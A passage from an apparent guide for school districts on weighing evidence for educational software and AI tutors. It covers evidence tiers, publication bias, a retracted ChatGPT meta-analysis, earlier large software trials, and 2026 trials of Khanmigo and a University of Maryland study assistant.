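Choosing by tier alone can also go wrong, because the tier doesn't account for the size of the effect. If a trial randomised 40,000 students individually, an effect of 0.02 SD would be just large enough to be statistically significant. That is less than one point on the district's test, but it would earn the same Tier 1 rating as an effect ten times larger.

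A study's tier also does not show who paid for it. The regulation defines "independent evaluation", but its definitions of the four tiers do not require one. They also do not specify what the comparison group must receive, so a tutor can qualify by producing better results than no extra help. They have no rule about product versions, so a company can keep displaying a badge from a trial of an old version.

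The most serious omission is null results, meaning studies that find no significant effect. Suppose a tutor has no effect and its maker runs ten good trials. Each has a 2.5 per cent chance of showing a significant benefit by luck, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.975¹⁰, or about 22 per cent. One such trial could earn Tier 1. The null results would not count against it, because only significant harm can disqualify a product, and harm found in a different study counts only if it appears in a Clearinghouse report. That safeguard is now weak for new products. A company whose one excellent trial found no effect would get no tier from it, while a rival with a favourable correlation would get Tier 3.

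There is a reasonable case for the one-study rule. Few products have even one good trial, and if the law required three, hardly any would qualify and companies would have less reason to pay for the first. A null result may also come from a school that barely used the product. The tiers were a minimum for spending public money and were never meant to replace judgment. *Using evidence to strengthen education investment*, the federal guidance, advises states and districts to consider all the relevant evidence, even though the law requires only one study. The rule is defensible as a minimum, but it works badly as a badge because buyers can't tell from the badge how many other studies there were.

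### England's padlock ratings

The Education Endowment Foundation (EEF), a charity that funds trials in English schools, grades studies in a way that avoids some of these problems. It gives each trial zero to five padlocks for how secure the finding is, so a trial that found no effect can still earn all five. The EEF hires evaluators independent of the product's developer, publishes their reports even when the results are disappointing, and shows the estimated effect and cost next to the padlocks.

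Evaluators score a trial on its design, on how small an effect it could reliably detect, and on how many students it lost. The lowest of the three scores sets the starting number of padlocks, and evaluators can remove padlocks for other problems, such as schools in the comparison group getting access to the product. For five padlocks, a trial has to be randomised, lose no more than about 10 per cent of its students, and have a good chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 SD.

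That last threshold is lenient for educational software. The hypothetical trial with 4,000 students in 160 classes would pass because it had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.19 SD, but it would usually miss the tutor's true effect of 0.10 SD. A district that reads "no effect, five padlocks" should check the confidence interval before concluding that a product is useless.

A padlock rating also requires that someone has run a trial. The EEF grades the trials it funds, so a district considering an American AI tutor will often find no padlock rating for it.

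### When the evidence is a review of many studies

One way to avoid relying on a single lucky study is a meta-analysis, which averages the effect sizes from many studies, usually giving more weight to the more precise ones. Many rankings of evidence, especially in medicine, place meta-analyses above any single trial.

In May 2025, Jin Wang and Wenxiang Fan of Hangzhou Normal University published a meta-analysis of 51 studies of ChatGPT in education. They reported an effect on learning performance of g = 0.867 (g is an effect size with a small correction for sample size), which would move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 81st. They recommended using ChatGPT widely across grade levels. Ben Williamson, an education researcher at the University of Edinburgh, told 404 Media that readers had accessed the paper almost 400,000 times within a month (*'Nature' Publisher Retracts Paper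 on the Benefits of ChatGPT in Education*, 2026). Other researchers later cited it more than 500 times.

The journal retracted Wang and Fan (2025) on 22 April 2026, citing discrepancies that undermined the editor's confidence in the analysis and its conclusions. Magnus Ingebrigtsen and Marko Lukic, of the Arctic University of Norway, had asked for a retraction within about two months of the paper's publication. In *Substantial Errors Invalidate the Conclusion from Wang and Fan (2025) About ChatGPT*, they reported many errors in the numbers Wang and Fan had taken from the original studies, inconsistent reporting, and problems in the analysis.

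Plagiarism Today's *Study Claiming AI Helps Students Learn Retracted* reports that the number of included studies varied within Wang and Fan's paper and that they had not weighted the studies properly. Their own forest plot, a chart of each study's result and the combined average, pointed to an effect nearer 0.5 than 0.867. Ingebrigtsen and Lukic also objected to some of the included studies, including a retracted one, some that Wang and Fan had mislabelled, and others that were very small or had implausibly large effects.

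Even with the arithmetic corrected, the conclusion would not have held. In *Color Me Confounded*, Lawson, Martella and colleagues (2026) reviewed the original studies. Of the 51 articles, one was a duplicate, one was itself a meta-analysis, one did not compare an experimental group with a control group, and two covered students who never used ChatGPT themselves. Removing these and the retracted article left 46 comparisons. Ten of them did not measure learning directly, and in eight the ChatGPT group could use ChatGPT during the final test. Only the other 28 measured learning in a way that could support the conclusion.

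The ChatGPT group did better in 18 of those 28. Lawson and colleagues then checked whether the two groups had similar teaching methods, test practice and time to learn. They could confirm this for only two of the 18. Six clearly failed the check, often because the ChatGPT group had received feedback or help that the other group had not, and ten did not report enough to tell.

Their standard is stricter than some deployers need. A school whose students currently get no feedback on their essays may be happy to credit ChatGPT with providing it, even if a teacher could have done the same. A study that leaves out details may also still be sound. When Lawson and colleagues gave unclear cases the benefit of the doubt, 29 of the 46 comparisons passed. But no school should want to credit ChatGPT with gains from extra practice for the test, or to count scores from students who had ChatGPT open during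 the exam.

### Studies that never appear

Even a flawless meta-analysis can be very inaccurate if the available studies are a biased selection. Researchers are more likely to write up significant results, and journals are more likely to accept them. This is called publication bias, and it exaggerates effects most when studies are small.

Suppose the true effect of an AI tutor is 0.10 SD and many researchers test it with 30 students in each group. With groups that small, an estimated effect has to exceed about 0.5 SD to be statistically significant. If only significant benefits are published, the published effects will average about 0.6 SD, six times the true effect. Adding more of these studies to a meta-analysis makes the inflated estimate look more certain.

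Statisticians can look for signs of missing studies, such as small studies reporting much larger effects than big ones, but every correction relies on assumptions about which studies went missing. *Meta-analyses in psychology often overestimate evidence for and size of effects* describes a catch-22 in which choosing the right correction requires knowing conditions that only a correct adjustment could reveal. The paper addresses this by running many models with different assumptions and giving more weight to those that better predict the observed results. With this approach, it found that more than 60 per cent of meta-analyses in psychology overestimated the evidence for an effect.

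*Adjusting for Publication Bias Reveals No Evidence for the Effect of ChatGPT* reanalysed Wang and Fan's studies. After adjustment for publication bias, the effects shrank greatly and the evidence for a benefit disappeared. *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning*, a later and broader analysis by František Bartoš and colleagues, covers 1,840 effect sizes from 67 meta-analyses of AI in education, including AI from before ChatGPT. It found strong evidence of severe publication bias. The adjusted average effect was 0.196 SD, about a third of the unadjusted figure, with a 95 per cent credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) from 0.000 to 0.323.

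For a deployer, the prediction interval Bartoš and colleagues report is more informative than their average. It estimates where the effect in a new study would probably fall, and it runs from −1.521 to 1.908 SD, so the average is compatible with a particular product doing great harm or great good. Bartoš and colleagues looked for types of use that reliably helped and found none. They consider it plausible that AI can improve learning, but think the existing studies are too poor to base policy on.

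Narrower reviews are somewhat more encouraging. *LLAMA LIMA* (2026), which its researchers update as new studies of generative AI in mathematics appear, reports an adjusted effect of 0.50 SD and finds weak evidence against publication bias. The interval around that estimate runs from 0.00 to 0.72, so it does not contradict the lower figure. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* found no sign of publication bias in studies of learning to program, and its small average effect stayed between 0.06 and 0.21 SD when the researchers left out any one study.

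Contractor and Reyes instead excluded weak studies before averaging. Their average of 0.19 SD comes from 14 randomised experiments, each with at least 50 students, a group that had no AI, and a test that everyone took without it. This is almost the same as the adjusted figure from Bartoš and colleagues. The agreement is some reassurance that the typical effect is well below 0.867, although the two reviews cover different kinds of AI and the match is partly luck.

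A district can use a good review to check whether a company's claim is out of line with other results. If careful reviews find an average gain closer to 0.2 SD, a company that advertises a gain of 0.8 SD for its AI tutor needs unusually strong evidence. But to decide on a particular tutor, the district has to find the few studies in the review that tested something similar on similar students and compared it with what the district's own students do now.

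## What large trials of classroom software found before generative AI

Schools were buying software marketed as a way to raise test scores long before generative AI, and by 2001 the research looked encouraging. A review that year by Murphy and colleagues found 31 acceptable studies among 195, with average effects of 0.35 SD in reading and 0.45 SD in mathematics. But many studies of classroom software were small or poorly designed, or had a sponsor with an interest in the result, so Congress ordered a large randomised trial. The results of that trial and later ones give a deployer an estimate of what to expect from a new product before looking at the seller's figures.

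### The trial that Congress ordered

The Department of Education chose 16 of the 160 products that companies submitted, favouring those with some existing evidence. Twelve of the 16 had won or been nominated for awards. *Effectiveness of Reading and Mathematics Software Products* (Dynarski, Agodini and colleagues, 2007) reports results from the 2004–05 school year for 15 products, counting one reading program twice because two grades used it, so accounts of the study give either number.

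The trial included 33 districts, 132 schools and 439 teachers, mostly in poorer areas. Within each school, the researchers randomly assigned teachers who had volunteered either to use the software or to teach as usual with whatever programs they already had. The researchers tested 9,424 students in both autumn and spring.

| Software | Effect on test scores | Smallest effect the trial could reliably detect | Logged use per student |
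|---|---|---|---|
| First-grade reading | 0.03 SD | 0.09 SD | 29 hours a year |
| Fourth-grade reading | 0.02 SD | 0.09 SD | 7 to 20 hours, depending on the product |
| Sixth-grade mathematics | 0.07 SD | 0.13 SD | 17 hours |
| Algebra | −0.06 SD | 0.12 SD | 15 hours |

None of the four effects was statistically significant. The trial was easily large enough to detect gains like those in the 2001 review, so it is good evidence that these products, on average, did not produce them. It can't rule out smaller gains. The confidence interval for sixth-grade mathematics, for example, runs from just below zero to about 0.16 SD. Even so, between 86 and 92 per cent of teachers, depending on the grade, said they would use the software again.

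A second report, *Effectiveness of Reading and Mathematics Software Products* (Campuzano, Dynarski and colleagues, 2009), used two years of combined data to estimate the effect of each of ten products. Only LeapTrack, a fourth-grade reading program, had a statistically significant benefit, of about 0.09 SD. Of the other nine estimates, five were above zero and four below. Two of the five, for Destination Reading and Larson Pre-Algebra, were about as large as LeapTrack's but less precise, and their confidence intervals included zero.

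If none of the ten products had worked, the chance that at least one would show a gain as clear as LeapTrack's would have been roughly 5 per cent. LeapTrack probably helped a little, but a district would have been wise to look for a second trial before paying much for it.

### The industry's objections

The software industry disputed the 2007 results within days. In a statement quoted in THE Journal's *DOE Software Study* (2007), the Software and Information Industry Association said it had heard of too little training, too little time with the software and a poor match between the software and local lessons. It also said the first year was too early to draw conclusions.

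The companies had trained the teachers, and at least 94 per cent of teachers in every grade attended. The researchers bought computers and headphones where schools lacked them, and most technical faults were brief. The complaint about training still has some merit. When the training ended, 95 per cent of first-grade teachers felt prepared, but by mid-autumn only 60 per cent thought it had prepared them adequately. Other trade groups pointed to a programme called eMINTS, which included more than 200 hours of teacher training and, they said, led to much higher scores. If software needs that much training to work, its maker should test and price the software and training together.

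In the second report, Campuzano and colleagues tested whether teachers needed more time with the software by following 115 of them into a second year with new students. The effects of the reading software did not change significantly. The algebra results improved, while the sixth-grade mathematics results got worse. Only about a quarter of the original teachers were still in the study, so this isn't a strong test, but it gives little support to the idea that experience generally turns a null result into a gain.

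Companies also complained that averaging products together hid the good ones (Trotter, 2007, *Major Study on Software Stirs Debate*). They had volunteered on the understanding that the researchers would publish only averages. The 2009 report covered ten products separately and found no significant effect for nine of them, which mostly answers the complaint. However, Read 180 was not among the ten, and one of the critics was a vice president at its publisher, Scholastic.

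The most serious objection was that students had barely used the software. They spent about 10 per cent of their reading or mathematics time on it. Sixth-grade teachers reported scheduling nearly two hours a week, close to the lowest amount that any of the companies recommended. But the logs, which two of the three products kept, show 17 hours a year. Spread over the 25 weeks of use that teachers reported, that is about 40 minutes a week. (A district that wants to know how much its students use a product should look at the logs.)

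If low use explained the results, classes that used the software more should have gained more. This happened only in fourth-grade reading, where 17 extra hours of use a year were associated with an effect about 0.10 SD larger. In first-grade reading and sixth-grade mathematics, the effect did not vary detectably with use. In algebra, heavier use was associated with worse results, but the association was not statistically significant. The extra hours may not have caused the larger effect in fourth grade, because teachers may have used the software more when it seemed to be going well.

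Mark Dynarski, who led the study, told Trotter that 10 per cent probably reflected teachers' professional judgment about how often to use the products. That answer is enough for a district buying software, because its own teachers and students will choose how much to use it, and the trial measured the result of such choices. A researcher who wants to know what the software could do with three times the use cannot learn that from the trial.

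Christopher Dede, an education professor at Harvard, objected that the study had looked only at older approaches. Someone selling an AI tutor could now make the same objection more strongly, since none of these programs could discuss a student's reasoning. The objection is a reason to run new trials rather than skip them, because the older programs also had encouraging studies.

### One Laptop per Child in Peru

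A simpler possible remedy for low use was to give every child a computer. One Laptop per Child was a non-profit project that designed cheap, sturdy laptops for children in poor countries, and Peru became one of its largest customers. Cristia, Ibarrarán and colleagues (2017), in *Technology and Child Development*, studied 318 rural primary schools, some of which had received the laptops by lottery. After 15 months, the schools with the programme had 1.18 computers per student, up from 0.12. Children used computers much more at school and at home, but the researchers found no effect on mathematics or language scores and only inconclusive signs of better general cognitive skills.

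Those signs did not hold up in *Laptops in the Long Run* (Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues, 2025), which used ten years of records from 531 schools. It found no significant effect on academic performance, on how many students finished primary or secondary school, or on university enrolment. It also found some evidence that students in the laptop schools moved through the grades more slowly. The children became better at using computers, but their cognitive skills did not improve.

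This result is more useful for ruling out the argument that access to technology is enough than for judging any particular product. The programme supplied laptops and some training, but teachers' digital skills did not improve and they made little use of the laptops in lessons. A ministry that gives every student an AI account and leaves teachers to work out how to use it is doing something similar. Cato Institute's *The Effects of the One Laptop per Child Program in Peru* notes that where technology has raised scores in developing countries, it has often been part of a structured programme with extra teaching time and guided learning.

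### Products that did raise scores

ASSISTments is a free online tool for mathematics homework. Teachers assign problems, often from their usual textbook. Students find out at once whether each answer is right and can ask for hints, and the teacher sees the next morning which problems went badly. *Online Mathematics Homework Increases Student Achievement* (Roschelle, Feng and colleagues, 2016) reports a trial in 43 schools in Maine, where the state already gave every seventh-grader a laptop. The trial randomised schools and gave teachers a year to get used to the tool before measuring its effect on a new group of 2,850 students. Students who used ASSISTments scored about 0.18 SD higher on a standardised test than the comparison group, and the gains were largest among students who started out behind. A later trial in North Carolina, which the pandemic interrupted, found that students scored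 about 0.10 SD higher a year after using the tool.

Trials of Cognitive Tutor Algebra I support the industry's complaint about first-year results. The product combines a textbook course with software that follows each student's steps through a problem and uses them to choose the next problem. In the congressional study, its estimated effect was slightly negative and not statistically significant. *Effectiveness of Cognitive Tutor Algebra I at Scale* (Pane, Griffin and colleagues, 2014) reports a later and much larger trial, with 147 schools in seven states. The first year again showed no benefit. In the second year, with new students, those in high schools that used the product scored about 0.20 SD higher than those in comparison schools. The estimate for middle schools that year was similar in size but not statistically significant.

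A district that had cancelled after one year would have missed that gain. But the sixth-grade products in the congressional study did worse with time, so the trial doesn't justify giving every company a second year after a bad first one. A district could reasonably agree to a second year if the company says in advance what should improve and agrees to have it tested.

Reviews of adaptive mathematics practice, which adjusts the problems to the student, are also fairly positive. *Upgrading Education with Technology* (Escueta, Nickow and colleagues, 2020) counted 30 randomised trials of computer-assisted learning, of which 20 found a significant benefit, mostly in mathematics. This count gives little information about the size of the benefits, and publication bias may have kept some null results out. Still, 20 out of 30 is far more than chance would produce if none of the programs worked.

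One of the largest effects came from Mindspark, an Indian program that starts students at their actual level rather than their grade level. Muralidharan, Singh and Ganimian (2019), in *Disrupting Education?*, offered free places by lottery at after-school centres in Delhi. After four and a half months, lottery winners scored 0.37 SD higher than losers in mathematics and 0.23 SD higher in Hindi. Each session was split equally between the software and small-group teaching by an assistant, so the trial can't separate their effects, and much of the gain may come from the extra hours of instruction.

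The three products may have succeeded because they had a fixed place in the student's week. ASSISTments replaced homework that students had to do anyway, Cognitive Tutor was the algebra course, and Mindspark had its own sessions with an adult in the room. All three also gave students practice at a suitable level and told them quickly whether they were right, but this can't fully explain their success, because nearly all the products in the congressional study did the same. The scheduling explanation is still a guess from a handful of cases, and Cognitive Tutor was also the whole course in the trial where it failed.

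### Education trials in general

Other kinds of educational programme have also disappointed their backers. *Rigorous Large-Scale Educational RCTs are Often Uninformative* (Lortie-Forgues and Inglis, 2019) covers 141 trials with 1.2 million students. The EEF commissioned 82 of them, and its American counterpart, which also ran the congressional study, commissioned the other 59. The programmes ranged from phonics to chess lessons. Both bodies pick programmes that look promising and publish every result, so publication bias should not have inflated the average effect.

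That average was 0.06 SD. It fell to 0.04 SD when more precise trials got more weight, and the median was 0.03 SD. Loughborough University's *Uninformative trials and their causes* translates 0.06 SD into a 51.7 per cent chance that a random student with the programme outscores a random student without it, compared with 50 per cent if the programme did nothing.

For each trial, Lortie-Forgues and Inglis also calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how likely the results would be if the programme worked with how likely they would be if it had no effect. They called a trial uninformative if neither possibility made the results at least three times as likely as the other did. By this measure, 40 per cent of the trials were uninformative, 38 per cent favoured no effect and 23 per cent favoured a benefit. The typical trial was too imprecise for the effects being studied. Confidence intervals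 were 0.30 SD wide on average, five times the average effect.

They offer three explanations: the research behind the programmes may be unreliable, the programmes may be poor translations of sound research, or they may work but have effects too small for these trials to detect. Poor translation is a particular risk for anyone buying a product after a successful pilot. The average effect in the EEF's trials was 0.05 SD under favourable conditions, often with the developer closely involved, and 0.01 SD under ordinary conditions.

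Sims and Anders returned to the problem with colleagues in *Experimental education research* and found that EEF trials had become no more precise by 2025. They propose that randomised trials should mostly test ideas about how learning works, using narrower tests on which effects are larger. For decisions about programmes already in wide use, they often prefer quasi-experiments, which are cheaper and can draw on the records of far more students. They cite a comparison of the two methods for 14 primary school programmes in England, in which the typical error from the lack of random assignment was only 0.03 SD. In a second comparison, of four programmes, it was 0.01 SD.

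An error of 0.03 SD is small compared with the effects claimed in most brochures, but it is half of the average effect in the 141 trials. A good quasi-experiment could therefore expose a false claim of 0.30 SD, but could not easily confirm a true one of 0.05 SD. Sims and colleagues add that their reassurance applies only to comparisons between schools that adopted a programme and schools that did not. Differences between students who choose to use something and students who don't are much harder to correct for, and software companies very often compare these two groups.

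### The five-percent problem

Companies that sell learning software usually recommend a minimum amount of use, such as 30 minutes a week, and report results for the students who reach it. Laurence Holt's *The 5 Percent Problem* (Education Next, 2024) examined how many students do. Khan Academy had studied its mathematics practice program in 99 districts and reported a gain of 0.26 SD for students who used it as recommended, who were 4.7 per cent of the total. Holt found that other companies reported results in the same way.

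Such a group can look impressive even if the product does nothing. Suppose a district gives 10,000 students a practice program that has no effect. A fifth of the students are unusually determined and will gain 20 points on the state test this year, while the others will gain 10. The determined students are also much more likely to do their 30 minutes a week.

| | Students | Gain over the year | Number who reach 30 minutes a week |
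|---|---|---|---|
| Determined students | 2,000 | 20 points | 400 |
| Other students | 8,000 | 10 points | 100 |

Of the 10,000 students, 500 (5 per cent) use the program as recommended, and 400 of those 500 are determined. Their average gain is (400 × 20 + 100 × 10) ÷ 500 = 18 points. The other 9,500 students gain 11.7 points on average. The company can truthfully report that students who followed its recommendation gained 54 per cent more than those who did not. With an SD of 40 points, the difference is 0.16 SD, close to what ASSISTments achieved in Maine, and with this many students it would be highly statistically significant. Matching students on September scores would not remove a difference in determination, as with the invented tutor's volunteers.

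Random assignment does not prevent bias if a study later drops students who did not complete the program. Dynarski and colleagues describe an early trial of Fast ForWord, a program of language exercises, by researchers affiliated with the company that distributed it. The researchers assigned students at random, then dropped those who had not completed the program by the company's own definition. They therefore compared the more persistent students in the Fast ForWord group with the whole control group. Rouse and Krueger (2004) ran an independent trial and found a small gain on a computer-based test of language skills but none on a standardised reading test.

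Companies reasonably reply that a product can't help students who don't use it. They are right about what the product might do for those who do, and the gain of 0.26 SD could be partly real. But even if the whole 0.16 SD in the example were real, and the program had no effect on the other 95% of students, the average gain across the 10,000 students the district is paying for would be 0.05 × 0.16 = 0.008 SD, or about a third of a point.

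A company that believes more use would bring larger gains can test this by trying to increase use in a randomly chosen half of the participating schools. It could give those schools a coach or a fixed period for the software, then compare the average scores of all their students with those of all students in the other schools. If the extra use helps, scores will be higher in the schools that got this support. Until someone runs such a trial, a district should ask for the product's average effect on all students who were offered it and for the share who used it as recommended.

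### What gain to expect

Kraft proposed benchmarks for effects on standardised tests, based on the results of well-designed studies of school programmes. An effect below 0.05 SD is small, from 0.05 to just under 0.20 SD is medium, and 0.20 SD or more is large. Under older rules of thumb in psychology, 0.2 SD is small and 0.8 SD is large, a standard that almost nothing in education meets. By Kraft's benchmarks, the invented tutor's 0.10 SD would be a medium effect. Of the ten products that Campuzano and colleagues tested, three had medium estimates and the other seven had small or negative ones.

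Kraft also recommends considering cost, and counts anything under $500 per student as cheap. In 2004 the mathematics products cost about $15 to $18 per student a year and the reading products about $100. At those prices even a gain of 0.05 SD could be worth the money, as long as the software does not replace better teaching.

Before seeing evidence about a particular product, a deployer might reasonably expect a gain of about 0.05 SD on a broad test, averaged over everyone offered it. Most products would fall between −0.03 and 0.13 SD, perhaps a quarter would do slight harm, and around one in thirty would reach 0.20 SD. These figures assume a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.08, a rough judgment based on the trials above. Someone who thinks AI tutors are fundamentally different from earlier software could use a wider curve.

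The expectation is useful because it can be combined with a new result. Suppose a sound trial of a tutor finds 0.30 SD, with a standard error of 0.10 (the confidence interval is then about 0.10 to 0.50). The usual method weights each figure by one over the square of its uncertainty, which gives 1 ÷ 0.08² = 156 for the starting expectation and 1 ÷ 0.10² = 100 for the trial:

best estimate = (156 × 0.05 + 100 × 0.30) ÷ 256 ≈ 0.15 SD

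The district should plan on about half of the published gain, even though nothing was wrong with the trial. If the trial were large enough to cut its standard error to 0.03, the best estimate would rise to about 0.27 SD. If the tutor's maker had paid for the study, the district should lower its estimate further.

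## Reading the large trials of AI tutors

The expectation of about 0.05 SD comes mostly from studies of software that could mark answers and show stored hints but could not discuss a student's reasoning. Several large studies of AI tutors that can discuss it came out in 2026. Three of these studies do not fully support the conclusions reported from them, which are that one tutor added nothing, another lowered students' grades, and a third was associated with three extra months of learning.

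### Khanmigo in Tennessee

Oreopoulos and Low ran their trial in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee, from 2024 to 2026. Students who were behind in mathematics already had a daily remedial session of 25 to 40 minutes, in groups of about four to eight. In each school, the researchers randomly chose one or two of the three grades to spend these sessions on Khan Academy, which set exercises based on each student's latest test scores. Students could open Khanmigo with one click for questions and hints, but it withheld answers. The other grades continued their sessions as before. In all, 28 grades had the program and 25 did not.

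Because the sessions were compulsory, students practised for about 30 minutes a week, which is close to what Khan Academy recommends and far more than most schools manage.

Students leave remedial sessions when their scores improve, so the researchers kept every student in the analysis from the first session onwards. Analysing only those still attending would have excluded the students the program had helped most, and more of them from the grades that had it. The comparison is still fair, but the estimate is diluted because 40 per cent of the students had left the sessions by the last term.

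Access to the program raised scores by 0.02 SD in the first year and 0.08 SD in the second. The average over both years was 0.06 SD a year, with a confidence interval from just below zero to about 0.13. The larger effect in the second year is consistent with the rise in practice from 5.7 to 10.8 hours per student, but the difference between years could easily be due to chance. In the second year, students in the chosen grades spent on average 61 per cent of their terms in the sessions. Dividing the unrounded second-year effect, 0.084 SD, by 0.61 gives about 0.14 SD for a student who stayed all year. This is an upper limit if the students who left kept some of their gains, because the calculation treats the whole effect as coming from time spent in the sessions.

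A district that had expected 0.05 SD, and combined that with the two-year result in the way described earlier, would now expect 0.06 and be a good deal surer of the number. The license costs about $15 per student a year and the sessions were already staffed, so the gain is cheap. The trial used the same test that Khan Academy uses to choose students' exercises. The researchers also registered the state's end-of-year test, which has no such link, as a main outcome, but its results were not ready when the paper came out in August 2026, so that check is still outstanding.

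### Did the AI add anything?

Barshay (2026), in *Students didn't get answers from Khanmigo. They didn't want its questions, either*, concluded that Khan Academy appeared to help but its AI tutor, Khanmigo, added nothing. The trial alone can't show this, because no group had Khan Academy without Khanmigo. The chosen grades got new exercises, a new way of matching exercises to students, and an AI tutor all at once. In 14 of the 18 schools, the other grades also used mathematics software, such as IXL or Zearn.

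The conclusion depends on an earlier study by Eames and colleagues, which Oreopoulos and Low use as a benchmark. It estimated how much students gain per hour of Khan Academy practice without AI, on the same test:

| | Gain per hour | Gain from 10.8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, average classroom | 0.0047 SD | 0.051 SD |
| Without AI, classrooms that turned practice into mastered skills most efficiently | 0.0086 SD | 0.093 SD |
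| With Khanmigo, Tennessee, second year | 0.0079 SD | 0.085 SD |

The Tennessee figure falls between the other two, so practice alone could explain the whole gain. But its confidence interval is wide, at roughly 0.000 to 0.016 SD per hour. Compared with the average classroom, Khanmigo could have raised scores by more than 0.1 SD over the year or lowered them by nearly 0.05 SD. The benchmark study is also a quasi-experiment, and it found smaller gains per hour for weaker students. The Tennessee sessions included only weaker students, so it is somewhat more plausible that the AI helped. However, the sessions were supervised, which may have made each hour more productive with or without AI.

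The logs are better evidence that Khanmigo contributed little to students' scores, because they show that students rarely talked to it. Of the 563 students covered in the second year, 96 per cent messaged the tutor at least once, but the median student did so on only a third of the days they practised, and in 17 per cent of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. About 39 per cent of the messages were bare answers to Khanmigo's questions, 24 per cent were clicks on suggested prompts, 13 per cent were things like "idk" or requests for the answer, and 9 per cent had nothing to do with mathematics. Only about one message in seven contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning.

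Oreopoulos and Low also compared students within the grades that had the program. Students who mastered more skills per week gained more. Once the researchers adjusted for this, students who chatted more with Khanmigo did not gain more. This is weaker evidence against the tutor than it looks, because students may turn to it when they are struggling, and if it did help some of them master skills, adjusting for skills mastered would hide that benefit.

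To separate the effect of the AI from the effect of the practice, a trial has to give both groups the same software. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* describes such a trial in the same district, with more than 6,000 middle-school students and a practice program called Numi. The researchers randomised whether students had the AI tutor, whether they had to master a skill before moving on, and which of two topics they practised. On a test a week later, the AI produced no significant improvement overall, according to the review by Walker and colleagues. It raised scores on the material students had practised, but only for those who had to get three questions in a row right before advancing. Without the AI, a student who made a mistake saw a worked example, which is easy to skim. FutureEd's *From the Field* reports the researchers' view that the AI helped because it took students through the error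 instead.

The evidence supports moving a district's remedial sessions onto Khan Academy with Khanmigo, but it gives little support for paying extra for the AI if the district already has the exercises. Sal Khan, who runs Khan Academy, told Barshay that the low use matched what the organisation was seeing internally, and it has since redesigned the tutor.

### The University of Maryland's study assistant

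The University of Maryland built a chatbot, the Virtual Study Assistant, that answers questions using a course's readings, slides and recorded lectures. Before offering it to all 40,000 students, the provost asked Jing Liu, an education researcher at the university, to test it, according to Barshay's *Same researcher, opposite results* (2026). Instructors volunteered, and the university's *AI Pilot Research Study* shows that at least two people teaching the same course had to agree to take part before instructors were randomly assigned. The researchers grouped 30 instructors by identical or similar courses and randomly chose half of them to have the assistant in autumn 2025.

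Liu, Sweet and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*, reported results for 2,379 students in October. Within the same course, final grades were 0.37 standard deviations (SD) lower in sections where students had an AI assistant, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 36th. Participation in online course activities, such as quizzes and discussions, was 0.90 SD lower. The estimated loss in grades was larger for students whose parents had not been to college.

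Brendan Bartanen, an education professor, called the study ambitious and important but disputed its conclusions. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that only about 15 per cent of the students who had the assistant ever used it, and that about 40 per cent of those had a single session. In most courses, students hardly used it. The assistant also barely worked as a tutor, because the default setting gave direct answers and only two instructors ended the term with the tutoring mode switched on. When almost nobody uses a product, the expected result is no effect, and Bartanen thinks a reader could reasonably dismiss the findings on this ground alone.

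Dividing by take-up shows how big the problem is. If the assistant lowered grades only by harming the students who used it, then

effect on each user = effect of the offer ÷ take-up = −0.37 ÷ 0.15 ≈ −2.5 SD

A loss of 2.5 SD would take an average student to below the 1st percentile. For participation, the same division gives a loss of 6 SD. Plain GPT-4 lowered the exam scores of the Turkish high school students, who used it in every practice session, by about 0.19 SD. The 15 per cent figure covers all the classes with the assistant, and take-up may have been higher in the sections where the 0.37 SD loss was measured. But even at 30 per cent, each user would have lost more than 1.2 SD.

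Students' use of the assistant can't explain most of this damage. University of Maryland's *Fall 2025 AI Research Study* reports that the findings held even for students who had access to the assistant but never used it. Either offering the assistant changed the classes in some other way, or the two sets of classes differed for reasons unrelated to the offer.

Liu and colleagues favour the first explanation and argue that readers must consider the wider AI environment at the university and in society. *Students Got an AI Tutor Built for Their Class* (L O L G O P, 2026) is hostile to AI in schools but summarises the paper in some detail. It describes the idea as the assistant making AI seem more expected or permissible. A student who sees an official chatbot on the course page may feel freer to have ChatGPT do the homework, and the logs of the university's own tool would not record that.

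This could have happened, and heavy outsourcing does seem to harm learning, but the size of the effect is again hard to explain. Many undergraduates were already using ChatGPT by the autumn of 2025, so an official chatbot could only have changed the habits of the rest or made existing users rely on AI more. If a quarter of the class did either, each of those students would have had to lose about 1.5 SD. The homework scores don't fit this explanation well either. Students who outsource their homework usually get better marks for it, but Liu and colleagues found null or negative effects on those scores.

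Instructors who had a chatbot to answer questions may also have posted fewer discussion threads or set fewer online quizzes. Recorded participation would then have fallen even if students worked as hard as before. The drop would be a real effect of offering the chatbot, but it would have little to do with AI tutoring.

### Thirty instructors are a small sample

The second explanation is that the instructors with the assistant happened to be tougher graders or ran their courses with less online activity. Such a chance difference is plausible because the researchers randomised the 30 instructors rather than the 2,379 students.

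Suppose instructors' average grades differ for reasons unrelated to AI, with a standard deviation of 0.4 on the scale used for students. The gap between two random groups of 15 instructors then has a standard error of 0.4 × √(2 ÷ 15), or about 0.15. Even if the assistant had no effect, a gap of at least 0.29 SD in either direction would occur about one time in twenty. Adding students to each class would hardly change this. Comparing sections of the same course removes some of the variation but leaves fewer instructors to compare.

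A later version of the paper, *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, reports in its abstract that the loss across all courses was 0.29 SD and significant only at the 10 per cent level. The October abstract had given only the 0.37. Standard methods also tend to understate the uncertainty when the number of randomised groups is small, which is a greater concern with this trial's 30 instructors than with the 53 grades in Oreopoulos and Low's. Oreopoulos and Low still repeated their main analysis with a method designed for the problem. The probability of a result like theirs by chance was 5.1 per cent, just above the usual 5 per cent threshold.

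A smaller question is why the reported sample sizes differ. EDUCAUSE's *AI, AI Everywhere, and Not a Chance to Think*, which describes a conference session on the study, mentions more than 40 instructors and 3,000 students. Those may be the planned numbers, or the numbers before the researchers dropped courses they could not use. But if instructors withdrew after random assignment, the two groups may have become less alike, and a reader would want to know how many left each group.

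The university says the findings do not mean that AI tutors are inherently harmful, and that access to a tool is not by itself teaching. That reading is fair, because the trial is only weak evidence that having a chatbot on a course page does harm, though it is good evidence that students will mostly ignore one. A university could still reasonably delay a wider launch, since the results show no sign of a benefit.

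### A university trial with the opposite result

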